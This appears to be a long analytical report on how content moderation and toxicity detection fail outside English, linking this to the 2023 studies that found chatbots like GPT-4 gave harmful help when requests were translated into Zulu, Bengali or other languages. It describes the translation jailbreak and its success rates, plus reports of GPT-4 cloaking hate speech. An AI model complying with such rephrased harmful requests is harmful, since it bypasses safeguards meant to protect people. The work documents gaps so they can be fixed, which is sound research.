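Facebook told *The New York Times* that the numbers were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom work in other countries. The objection is fair, but the imbalance was very large. Americans made up about 10% of Facebook's users, so an 87% share means the company spent about 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere, and an 84% share means about 47 times as much.

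These percentages don't directly measure hate speech, and they are broken down by country instead of language, so the 13% includes Nigerians who post in English. They also come from a US presidential election year, when the company had an unusual reason to concentrate on the United States.

Facebook did not always cover languages well in the countries it gave high priority. Platformer's *The tier list* describes how the company ranked countries for protection around elections. India was in the top tier with Brazil and the United States and had a "war room" that monitored the network continuously, but employees still complained about the coverage of Hindi and Bengali. WIRED reported that Facebook also ranked countries by risk of violence, and that in December 2020 it lacked staff with the right local and language expertise for four of the ten countries in the top tier of that ranking.

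### Tests by outsiders

In 2019 the advocacy group Avaaz audited Facebook's moderation of Assamese, a language of north-east India, by reporting 213 of the clearest examples of hate speech it had found. Many of the posts it had collected attacked Bengali-speaking Muslims, some calling them "parasites" and "rats". Facebook removed 96 of the 213, or 45%, and some removals took up to three months, according to TIME. Facebook employed Assamese-speaking moderators, but they mostly waited for reports. Avaaz argued that the people under attack often lacked internet access or did not know how to report a post.

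In this test, Facebook failed to remove many hateful posts even after they were reported. The test had no equivalent set of English posts, so it cannot show whether Facebook treated Assamese speakers worse than English speakers.

In April 2020, Avaaz examined 104 Facebook posts and videos containing false claims about Covid-19 that fact-checkers had already debunked. Facebook had put no warning label on 29% of those in English, compared with 68% in Italian and 70% in Spanish. The sample was small, and spotting a debunked claim is a different task from recognising hate speech. But Spanish and Italian have plenty of digital text and were among the best-studied languages in hate speech research, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the gap.

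For *Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?*, the media development organisation Internews had translators review the Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Hindi versions of Facebook's and YouTube's content policies. Several asked the question in the title, because Facebook used the 1995 Oklahoma City bomber as an example of a dangerous individual without explaining who he was. In the Arabic text, a ban on "calls" for violence had become a ban on phone calls. The Amharic text was so poor that reviewers had to consult the English to understand it. The Bengali version followed the Indian standard and tended to use words that Hindus use rather than those that Muslims use.

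At the time of the review, Facebook offered its menus in 112 languages but its rules in only 76, and YouTube supported 71 languages but had translated its rules into only 52. The review shows that many people had no reliable way to learn what they could post or report, but it does not measure whether either company removed the right posts.

In *Auditing YouTube Content Moderation in Low Resource Language Settings*, Nigatu and Raji (2023) collected search results and recommendations in low-resource languages and interviewed Ethiopian users. In early findings presented at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, they concluded that moderation was failing in these languages and that YouTube's recommendations were spreading harmful material further. Besides failures to remove harmful videos, their method also covers the platform's promotion of them, which a test of classifiers would miss.

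A leaked document described how Facebook had used Google Translate to turn borderline posts into English so that English-speaking reviewers could judge them. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (Lien and Vishwanath, 2025) tested this practice using four Mandarin comments and their machine translations from the document. Lien and Vishwanath showed the originals to people in Taiwan and the translations to people in the United States, and asked whether each comment broke a platform's rules.

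One comment meant "go die" but apparently spelled it by sound, using characters for words such as "monkey". Google Translate translated it as "Monkey", and the Americans were less likely than the Taiwanese to object to it. The translation of another comment, about a politician's loyal fans, began with "Die", and the Americans were more likely to object to that one. The differences were statistically significant for three of the four comments. The Americans tended to miss harm in two of them and to raise a false alarm in the third.

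The study used only four comments, all borderline, so it cannot be used to estimate how often translation leads to a wrong decision. The groups also differed in nationality, and the researchers discarded 36% of the English responses for failing a quality check, compared with 12% of the Mandarin ones. The study still illustrates how translation can cause both kinds of error.

### Wrongful removals in Arabic

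During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Instagram blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa. Al-Aqsa is a mosque in Jerusalem and one of Islam's holiest sites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Facebook, which owns Instagram, said its algorithms had confused the mosque with an armed group, the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, commissioned BSR to review its decisions during the conflict. BSR's 2022 report found that a contractor's employee had added the hashtag to a block list after consulting a US government list of terrorist organisations. It also found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

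Speakers of a language with a classifier can therefore face more wrongful removals than speakers of a language without one. Without a classifier, a platform misses most hateful posts that nobody reports but makes few automatic mistakes. A poor classifier catches some of those posts but also flags harmless ones. The comparison between Arabic and Hebrew does not isolate the classifier's effect, because Meta also applied its rules on terrorist organisations much more often to Palestinian posts.

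In a later study, Walid Magdy of the University of Edinburgh and his colleagues examined almost 450 Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict that Facebook had deleted, and judged that more than half should have stayed up (University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict* (2025)). Because the sample included no posts that Facebook left up, the study measures only over-enforcement.

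### Interviews with users, moderators and engineers

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It published a report on each language in 2024 and 2025, and *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compared the four. Bhatia and Gabriel Nicholas had warned in 2023 about using language models to analyse non-English text.

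The researchers surveyed 562 frequent users of social media in ten countries. These are the shares who said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted:

| Language | Reported a removal or restriction |
|---|---|
| Tamil | 58% |
| Quechua | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% |
| Kiswahili | 22% |

The survey had no English-speaking comparison group and did not check whether the removals were mistakes, so it mainly shows how people experience moderation. Two-thirds of the Tamil speakers who had posts removed or restricted thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions, whether or not that was true.

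The interviews with moderators are more informative about causes. Moderators described reviewing 700 to 1,000 items a day, often in dialects they did not speak. A Tunisian moderator, for example, might have to judge posts from the Gulf. Kenyans handled most Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania, because contractors wanted to avoid hiring across borders. Former Quechua moderators worked from rules written in Spanish, and said they sometimes had to leave harmful Quechua posts up because the abusive terms had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule.

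Some Quechua speakers chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had noticed that platforms often left Quechua unmoderated. This is the closest known parallel on social media to translating a request into Zulu to get past GPT-4's refusals. The purpose could be quite different, since some of the Quechua users who spoke to the researchers wanted to discuss their people's rights without losing their posts. CDT published this finding more than a year after the chatbot papers, so Yong and colleagues could not have drawn on it.

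Some moderation problems came from platforms' rules rather than from language. Tamil speakers complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment, because rules written in the United States did not mention caste. Even a perfect Tamil classifier would leave such posts up if it applied those rules. TikTok, by contrast, adapted some of its rules to each country. It allowed videos about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, in Kenya but removed them in Tanzania, so Kiswahili speakers in the two countries could get different decisions about the same content.

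Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 people who build detection tools or language models, mostly for the same four languages. Some worked at Meta, TikTok or OpenAI, but more were academics. The two projects are not fully independent because Elswah worked on both, but these interviewees added technical detail that users and moderators could not provide.

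Several of them described how standard text processing damages text in their languages. Quechua builds long words from smaller units of meaning. *Rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", combines a root meaning "speak" with one ending for the future and another for emphasis. Common tokenizers, which split text into fragments for a language model, choose fragments by their frequency in the training text. Because that text contains little Quechua, they split Quechua words in the wrong places. A Quechua linguist reported much better results from a tokenizer based on the language's grammar.

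Software that reduces Tamil words to their roots turned a word for "nipples", common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", which the classifier then ignored. Multilingual encoders such as XLM-R don't need that step, so newer systems can avoid this mistake, though not the problem with tokenizers.

Interviews like these can identify causes that do not appear in an accuracy score, but they cannot show how common each cause is. People who build tools for a neglected language also have an interest in arguing for more investment in it.

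### Perspective's languages and European moderator counts

Most platforms keep their classifiers private, but Google let anyone use Perspective, the tool that researchers had tested with HateCheck and misspelled insults. Perspective scores toxicity in 18 languages, including Arabic, Indonesian, Hindi and Hindi in Latin letters, but not in Bengali, Urdu, Tamil or Swahili. Google has announced it will end the service after 2026, so researchers and smaller websites will lose one of the few detection tools they could examine from outside.

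Shahid and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek in which Perspective scored toxic content too low in Swahili and Hindi, and did better in English and German. The Hindi result is more serious than the Swahili one, which is unsurprising, because Perspective officially supports Hindi but not Swahili, and a website could reasonably have expected the tool to work in a supported language.

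Platforms were also secretive about their human reviewers. In 2019 Facebook refused to tell TIME how many Assamese moderators it had, saying the number alone would be misleading. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since required the largest platforms to publish such counts for the EU's official languages. X's first report, in autumn 2023, listed 2,294 moderators who worked in English, 81 in German, 52 in French, two in Italian and one in Polish.

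These counts don't show how accurate the decisions were. Facebook's objection to publishing the number alone has some merit, because some moderators work in several languages and software or translation may cover part of the gap. But one Polish speaker cannot review a whole country's posts at all hours. The law also covers none of the languages with the worst reported problems, such as Amharic, Assamese and Burmese, so their speakers still depend on leaks and voluntary statements for this information.

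### Lack of investment and technical limits

Companies usually attribute weak moderation in a language to a shortage of training data, which is the reason Facebook gave for having no Assamese classifier. However, a platform can create this data by paying people to label posts, as Facebook did for Burmese.

In 2019 a Facebook employee estimated that training a hate speech classifier for a new market takes 4,000 manual reviews a day, WIRED reported. At the pace that moderators described to Elswah and colleagues, four to six people could do that work. Even if careful labelling takes five times as long, 20 to 30 people could do it. Facebook made a profit of $29 billion in 2020. It told Reuters that it chose where to deploy AI according to market size and the risks in the country, so it did not present coverage as a purely technical matter.

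Platform policies are also partly responsible for the shortage of data available to outside researchers. The engineers who spoke to Shahid and colleagues complained that Meta, X and Reddit had restricted access to posts, partly to protect material for training their own language models. One Kiswahili researcher could no longer study how hateful slang had changed between two Kenyan elections.

Some limits would remain even with more spending. The lead engineer on hate speech at Facebook reportedly thought it impossible to build separate systems for the Arabic dialects, and employees wrote that there was barely enough content to maintain the single Arabic classifier. Hiring more Yemeni and Libyan reviewers would improve the labels and the final decisions, but the classifier would still have to identify each comment's dialect, often from a few words. Existing language identification software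 has trouble distinguishing even Tamil mixed with English from Kannada mixed with English.

The data scientist who estimated that Facebook removed less than 5% of hate speech believed both explanations. In the farewell post, the employee wrote that software was nowhere near understanding the meaning of speech with high precision. The employee also described feeling guilty about putting American English first while there was violence in Armenia and Ethiopia, and pointed out that one person was responsible for data science on violence and incitement worldwide. The data scientist urged the company to hire more people, writing that "we can afford it."

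## Warnings about generated text before October 2023

From about 2020, researchers used the kind of classifier that moderates people's posts to evaluate text written by language models, so these classifiers' weaknesses outside English became a problem for tests of model safety too. The warnings that followed varied a lot in quality. Some researchers counted harmful outputs in several languages. OpenAI admitted that it had not tested GPT-4's safeguards robustly outside English, and a few testers described what happened when they tried a chatbot in Farsi or Chinese.

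### Toxic continuations in English

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how readily language models continue ordinary text with something toxic. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) for each prompt. Perspective, Google's comment-scoring tool, then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

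The simplest measure was the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. For GPT-3, this was 87% for toxic prompts and 50% for harmless ones. The other four models had similar results.

These percentages are high partly because each model generated 25 continuations per prompt. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation would mean that about 2.7% of continuations were toxic. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reports a figure of 0.73% for GPT-4 on the same dataset. That seems to be a rate for single continuations, so it is not comparable with GPT-3's 50%.

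All of these results depend on Perspective, because there was too much text for people to label. Gehman and colleagues compared its toxicity ratings with their own and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents but only 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2. They also warned that such tools overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that mention minority groups.

Repeating the experiment in Hindi would require Hindi prompts, which a translator could supply, and a scorer that makes mistakes at the same rate in Hindi as in English, which is much harder to find. If a model's output were toxic 10% of the time in both languages, a scorer with different error rates could make it appear more toxic in one than in the other.

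| Scorer | Toxic text caught | Harmless text flagged | Toxicity rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Hindi, too strict | 90% | 20% | 27.0% |
| Hindi, too lenient | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |

A model that behaves identically across languages would look either much worse or somewhat safer in Hindi, depending on the classifier's error. Both errors are realistic. XLM-T flagged most of the positive Hindi statements about protected groups in Multilingual HateCheck, and Udupa and colleagues found that Perspective scored toxic Hindi too low.

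### Fill-in-the-blank tests in French and Arabic

Ousidhoum, Zhao and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with French in *Probing Toxic Content in Large Pre-Trained Language Models*. They tested language models in English, French and Arabic, the same languages covered by the 2019 work on hateful tweets that Ousidhoum had led.

The researchers wrote sentences that name a member of a social group, describe an everyday action and leave the reason blank for a model to fill in. For "An Arab man is on the basketball team because of his ___", BERT ranked "religion" and "race" above "height". The team generated 378,000 sentences in English, about 198,000 in French and 161,000 in Arabic, and trained a simple toxicity classifier for each language to score them.

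Toxicity classifiers often label a sentence toxic because it names a group, so the researchers first ran the classifiers on the sentences before any model had filled in the blank, and discarded those labeled toxic. This removed 10% of the sentences in English, 18% in Arabic and 84% in French. They had four training datasets each for English and Arabic, but knew of only one for French, their own 2019 dataset of tweets.

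Five experts also judged 100 completed sentences per language. The last column combines the sentences they found insulting with those they found stereotypical.

| Model | Language | Classifier: toxic | Experts: insulting or stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 14.3% | 37 of 100 |
| RoBERTa | English | 5.4% | – |
| GPT-2 | English | 5.5% | – |
| CamemBERT | French | 17.7% | 15 of 100 |
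| AraBERT | Arabic | 5.8% | 19 of 100 |

The classifiers rated the French model the most toxic of the five, but the experts found that it produced fewer than half as many bad sentences as English BERT. Ousidhoum and colleagues cautioned that the high French figure might only reflect how few sentences remained after the first step. The Arabic figures are uncertain too, because the experts' agreement on Arabic was just 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The three English models also differ by almost as much as the languages do, so readers could easily mistake an effect of the choice of model for an effect of language.

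The study is good evidence that models in all three languages produced stereotypes and insults from harmless prompts. It does not show in which language the problem was worst. None of the five models was a chatbot trained to refuse requests, so there were no refusals to compare.

Few researchers followed up this study in Arabic. *Toxic language detection*, a December 2023 review of Arabic datasets, includes only this study in its category for datasets that probe the toxicity of language models' output.

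*Cedille* (2022), a paper about a French language model, translated 50 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts into French by hand. When GPT-3 continued each prompt 25 times, it wrote at least one toxic continuation for 74% of them. Weighting the published English results by the number of toxic and harmless prompts gives about 58%, so GPT-3 may have been more toxic in French. But 50 prompts is a small sample, the prompts were slightly more toxic on average than the full English set, and a scorer may give similar text a higher toxicity score in one language than in another.

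GPT-2 scored 66% on the same test but could not write sensible French, so the Cedille team warned against comparing its score with the others. Automatic scorers return a number even for gibberish, which is much the same reason the researchers of October 2023 needed separate categories for nonsensical answers.

Google's May 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model also included tests of toxic output in several languages, so at least one large developer was testing languages other than English by then.

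### Toxic words added by translation

Translation software can make harmless text toxic, for example by adding an insult when it translates an English sentence about a neighbour. Meta had to consider this problem on a large scale when it built a translation system for 200 languages, described in *No Language Left Behind* (2022).

Meta's researchers chose word lists over classifiers because the available classifiers worked mostly in English and a few other languages. Professional translators started from an English list of toxic words, then added terms specific to their own cultures and inflected forms where the grammar required them. With these lists, a program can look for added toxicity, where a translation contains a listed word but the source sentence contains none. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had measured it across so many languages.

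Word lists let Meta cover far more languages than any hate speech dataset did, including languages with no labelled abuse. But the lists averaged 271 entries, and half the languages had 143 or fewer. Text in a language with a short list will tend to look less abusive than it is. A list also cannot detect hate expressed in ordinary words.

When Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from using any word on a list of slurs and profanity, the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%. Most of what Perspective scored as toxic evidently did not depend on the listed words.

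In October 2022 a follow-up, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, examined 164 of the 200 languages. Toxic words were especially common in translations that were unstable and depended little on the source sentence, and this pattern was stronger in languages with more toxicity overall. This suggests that the model made up many of the toxic words instead of translating them from the source.

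The researchers also asked people to look for toxic words that the lists had missed, but told them to mark only inflected forms of words already listed, not other words they personally considered toxic. The check therefore tested how well the lists covered inflected forms, but not whether the list-makers had left out important words.

This work measured accidental harm from a system designed to translate faithfully. It gave developers reason to expect worse behaviour in some languages than in others, but did not show whether a chatbot would refuse a dangerous request in those languages.

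### OpenAI's footnote on English testing

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the developer's safety work. In a footnote, OpenAI said that it had mostly designed and tested its safeguards in English and from an American point of view, and that most of the pretraining and safety training data was in English. It cited "some evidence" that the safeguards carry over to other languages, but said "they have not been robustly tested for multilingual performance".

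Readers of that footnote knew seven months before the October papers that GPT-4's refusals might be weaker in other languages, but OpenAI's only example of an error was "mistakenly classifying text as hateful" in another culture or language. Das and colleagues measured this over-flagging in ChatGPT two months later. The October papers reported the opposite failure, which the footnote did not mention.

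In a passage on disinformation, OpenAI reported that testers had got GPT-4 to write text favouring autocratic governments in several languages. OpenAI wrote that it needed more testing to learn whether the choice of language changed the model's output.

The system card also explains how classifiers helped teach GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI collected requests, mainly from its users, and sorted them by type of harm using its moderation classifier, GPT-4 itself and human reviewers. During training, a copy of GPT-4 acted as a second classifier, using written rules to label each answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or harmful content. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones.

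If either classifier misjudged Bengali text, the model would have received worse training in Bengali. Weaknesses in hate speech detection could plausibly have passed directly into chatbots this way, but OpenAI published too little to test this. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to forbidden requests, but did not break the figure down by language.

GPT-4's refusals were not fully reliable in English either, although OpenAI had tested that language most. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked how to say they hate Jews without Twitter taking the post down. The released version of GPT-4 disguised the hate speech as a polite statement of "strong disagreement and dislike" towards people "who follow Judaism".

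### Reports from Farsi

OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before release, and acknowledged that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. For *OpenAI's red team*, a *Financial Times* article of 14 April, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the roughly 50 testers. The testers included Paul Röttger, who had led the work on HateCheck, and Maarten Sap, one of Gehman's co-authors, so OpenAI had consulted people who knew the research on toxicity. Murgia does not quote Röttger, but Sap thought OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity.

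Roya Pakzad, the founder of the human rights non-profit Taraaz, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi. She told Murgia that its later versions still expressed overt stereotypes about marginalised groups, and that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. The article gives no counts. The difference it describes between the languages is in accuracy, and it mentions no request that GPT-4 refused in English but fulfilled in Farsi.

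That stronger claim comes from *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, a commentary by Nicholas and Bhatia published in September 2023. They write that OpenAI's testers asked a model for terrorist recruitment propaganda, and that it refused in English but complied in Farsi. They cite Murgia's article, but the reprint on Carnegie Mellon University's website does not include the story, which may have appeared in another version or come from a different source. The anecdote is believable, but its origin is still untraced.

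FilterWatch and Taraaz's guide for technology companies, *Navigating Tech and Human Rights in Iran* (2023), similarly reports that several prompts from GPT-4's system card still led to harmful content in Farsi, though OpenAI's safeguards handled them in English. The prompts included requests for a white nationalist's Twitter biography and for a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race.

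The second prompt is a poor example because the released GPT-4 also outlines such a program in English, after adding a caveat. OpenAI presents this in the system card as a remaining limitation. A Farsi answer with the same content would not show that the safeguards were weaker in Farsi.

The guide also came too late to count as an earlier warning. Taraaz's *Updates*, a log of the organisation's work, dates its release to 18 December 2023, two months after the chatbot papers. The tests may well be older, since Taraaz announced in March that it had tested GPT-4 in Farsi.

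In May 2023, Pakzad wrote about the history of red-teaming in her newsletter, *Humane AI*. According to Taraaz, the issue included advice on closing language gaps in red-teaming and dealing with test sets centred on English.

In May 2021 Taraaz had joined other human rights groups in protesting Facebook's and Twitter's removal of posts about the eviction of Palestinian families in Jerusalem. At least one person testing GPT-4 in another language therefore already knew how moderation could fail outside English.

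### Seven prompts in Chinese

The closest forerunner of the October experiments came from journalism. In April 2023 Macrina Wang (2023) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on a test of ChatGPT with seven false stories related to China. The testers asked for a news article promoting each story, once each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. ChatGPT declined six of the seven requests in English but generally complied in Chinese.

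Like the October papers, this test used the same requests in different languages and counted refusals. Seven prompts on one subject are too few to estimate a general rate, but the difference was large and anybody could have repeated the test.

A shortage of Chinese text is an unlikely explanation, since Chinese is a high-resource language. English safety training may have failed to carry over to Chinese, or the model may have learned the false stories as fact from Chinese websites. In a later NewsGuard audit, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They favoured the second kind of explanation, attributing the gap to the influence of Chinese state media on Mandarin sources. Better refusal training might not fix this problem, because the model would have learned the falsehoods as fact.

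In 2026 the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that every model it tested was still better at rejecting antisemitic tropes in English than in Farsi.

### The comparison with platform moderation

Nicholas and Bhatia, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, explicitly connected chatbots to social media. They wrote that platforms used to train a separate classifier for each language and type of harm, but were increasingly adapting general language models instead. Such a model learns a language that has little available text largely through its connections to English. For example, the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" may never appear together in its training text, but it can link them through their English equivalents.

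A model can produce fluent sentences in another language but still import English assumptions. The Basque word for "dove", *uso*, is often a homophobic insult. A model that has learned from English that doves stand for peace may treat the insult as harmless.

Nicholas and Bhatia argued that the lack of good text also makes it harder for companies to test and strengthen their safeguards, citing the Farsi story as an example. They wrote that the focus on English "closely resembles" the unequal way companies had distributed content moderation. They also pointed out that a malicious person could use a language with weaker safeguards to produce malicious code or election propaganda, so the gap endangers everyone, not only speakers of that language. They made the main argument of the October papers a month earlier, but without an experiment.

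Nicholas and Bhatia blamed the gap on incentives. Text on the public web is available to every developer, so a company that pays to create more of it in a language such as Tigrinya also helps its competitors. Academics have little reason to fill the gap, since work on English gets more attention. Of 5,290 recent NLP papers, 311 named English in the abstract and 27 named German, the next most common language. Another 4,720 named no language, which almost always means English. Nicholas and Bhatia wanted governments and foundations to fund local research groups, such as Masakhane for African languages, and competitions like EVALITA, whose datasets Google had used to improve its Italian moderation.

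The argument about incentives is convincing for training data but less so for safety testing. A company that tests its own chatbot in Farsi learns about its own product and gives little away to competitors. Testing is also cheap. GPT-4's testers each spent 10 to 40 hours, and most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour, so a tester at that rate cost at most about $4,000. The small markets that Nicholas and Bhatia also mention, or inattention, better explain why OpenAI did not test more languages thoroughly.

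### The order of events

By October 2023 it was public knowledge that OpenAI had tested GPT-4's safeguards mainly in English, and there were reports that chatbots behaved worse in Farsi and Chinese. Of the early tests described here, only NewsGuard's counted refusals of the same requests in different languages. It used seven prompts in languages with plenty of available text. None of the tests measured refusals in a low-resource language such as Zulu.

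| Date | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Gehman and colleagues | measurement, English only |
| August 2021 | Ousidhoum and colleagues | measurement in three languages, with a weak French classifier |
| February 2022 | *Cedille* | small measurement in French |
| July 2022 | *No Language Left Behind* | word lists for measuring toxicity in 200 languages |
| October 2022 | *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* | measurement in 164 languages |
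| March 2023 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | disclosure of limited testing, and a prediction of false alarms |
| 14 April 2023 | Murgia | anecdote about invented facts in Farsi |
| 26 April 2023 | Wang, NewsGuard | small measurement of refusals in English and Chinese |
| May 2023 | Google's PaLM 2 report | measurement in several languages |
| September 2023 | Nicholas and Bhatia | untraced anecdote about Farsi, and an argument from platform moderation |
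| October 2023 | the three chatbot papers | larger measurements of refusals and harmful answers |
| 18 December 2023 | *Navigating Tech and Human Rights in Iran* | examples of prompts that got past safeguards in Farsi |

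## The October 2023 chatbot tests compared with earlier findings

Earlier chatbot tests had covered well-resourced languages or used only a handful of prompts. In October 2023, three teams sent chatbots hundreds or thousands of requests in English and at least nine other languages, and counted the harmful answers. All three found more harmful answers outside English. Their best-known figures range from 10% to 79%, mainly because the teams counted different things.

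| | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | ChatGPT, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna |
| Requests per language | 520 | 315 | 2,800 |
| Languages besides English | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Translator of the requests | Google Translate | native speakers | Google Translate, corrected by professionals |
| Judge of the answers | people | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |

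### What each team measured

Yong and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. They translated GPT-4's answers back into English and sorted them by hand. The table gives the results for some of the languages.

| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
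| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The 79% figure counts success in any of the first four languages, so it describes a determined user who tries all four. The average success rate for one of these languages was 35%. If the successes had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%, so most of the increase from 35% to 79% comes from having four attempts. The combined rate was 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones.

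GPT-4 refused requests about equally rarely in Guarani and Zulu. It seems much safer in Guarani because two-thirds of its Guarani answers were unclear. In Hmong it refused fewer than one request in 20. Some of its apparent safety in these languages was therefore due to poor command of the language.

Deng and colleagues began with a pilot of 15 requests in 30 languages, in which ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. Those 15 came from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and were unusually hard, since their writers had meant them to get past safeguards. For the main test the team added 300 requests from a red-teaming dataset published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. These are the unsafe rates for plain requests:

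| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

GPT-4 gave only three unsafe answers out of 315 in English, so the claim that it was ten times less safe in low-resource languages than in English is weakly supported. The team's own comparison, which found a roughly threefold difference between low-resource languages and high-resource languages other than English, is based on more answers.

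The test by Wang and colleagues covered the widest range of subjects. Most of its 2,800 items came from a Chinese safety test, after the team had removed items specific to Chinese culture. The average in the last column excludes English.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Bengali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 8.1% | 18.3% | 37.4% | 15.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 10.3% | 21.6% | 17.0% | 21.9% | 18.7% |
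| Llama 2 | 14.6% | 26.5% | 36.5% | – | 23.6% |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 10.6% | 63.2% | 81.6% | 33.4% |

ChatGPT was ten times safer than Google's PaLM 2 in English, but only slightly safer on average in other languages, and less safe in Bengali. A good safety score in English therefore did not reliably indicate that a model was safe in other languages.

### Why the figures differ

Applying the same calculation to both GPT-4 tests removes part of the difference. Deng and colleagues also counted requests that succeeded in at least one of their three low-resource languages, and got 22.9%. That is the closest equivalent to the 79% from Yong and colleagues, but it is less than a third as high.

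The remaining difference comes mostly from the choice of languages. Where the tests overlap, the two teams got closely matching results for GPT-4, even though they used different requests, translators and judges. The results of the two teams that tested ChatGPT match less closely.

| Language | GPT-4, Yong and colleagues | GPT-4, Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT, Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues |
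|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% | 2.22% | 8.1% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% | 28.25% | 37.4% |

Bengali was classed as mid-resource in one GPT-4 test and low-resource in the other, but GPT-4's rate of harmful responses in Bengali was nearly the same in both. The very high rates come from Zulu, Scots Gaelic and Hmong, which only one team tested.

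Machine translation made little difference. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with Google's, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses outside English rose from 10.2% to 11.2%. This check covered none of the languages with the highest rates, for which machine translation is probably worse.

The two ChatGPT tests used the same version of the model, so differences in the test items, not in the model, can explain the gap between their Chinese figures. Six of the 14 categories used by Wang and colleagues contain instructions designed to mislead the model, which makes them closer to jailbreaks than to plain requests. A seventh, ChatGPT's worst, consists of multiple-choice questions about physical safety, scored against an answer key. If a model misinterprets one of these questions in Bengali, its answer is marked "unsafe" even though its safety training has not failed.

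The automatic judge also somewhat inflated the gap between English and other languages. In a sample of ChatGPT's answers to five kinds of request, human annotators rated 8.5% of the answers in seven other languages unsafe, compared with 10.4% for the automatic judge. For English, the rates were 2.3% and 2.0%. Using the human ratings lowers the ratio between the other languages and English from about five to just under four. The sample had no Bengali or Arabic answers, so it can't be used to check the 37.4% figure.

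A second 79% figure is also cited, from another experiment in which Deng and colleagues attached a published English jailbreak text to every request. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 28% of the requests in English and 41% on average in the other languages, and 79.05% of the requests succeeded in at least one language. The similarity to the other team's 79.04% is a coincidence. The jailbreak text caused most of the unsafe answers, and whether a language was high- or low-resource made little difference.

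### Six claims and their earlier evidence

The October papers stated or implied six claims that abuse detection researchers could have recognised. The table classifies each claim by what was known about it before October 2023.

| Claim | Status | Closest earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protection is weaker outside English | measured before | classifier scores and platform audits; for chatbots, seven prompts in Chinese |
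| English-heavy training data cause the gap | measured before for classifiers, suspected for chatbots | transfer experiments; OpenAI's footnote on GPT-4 |
| Changing the wording or script gets past safeguards | measured before | misspellings, mixed scripts, code-mixing |
| Training data in the target language are a remedy | measured before | gains from a few dozen labelled posts |
| A model can give fluent harmful help in a language where its refusals fail | new | none in a low-resource language |
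| Translation tools turn the gap into a risk for everyone | suspected before | Nicholas and Bhatia's argument of September 2023 |

In October 2023, there was better evidence about GPT-4's refusals in Zulu than about hate speech classifiers in Zulu. Earlier experiments on transferring classifiers between languages had mostly used European languages, and the AfriHate scores for Zulu came only in 2025.

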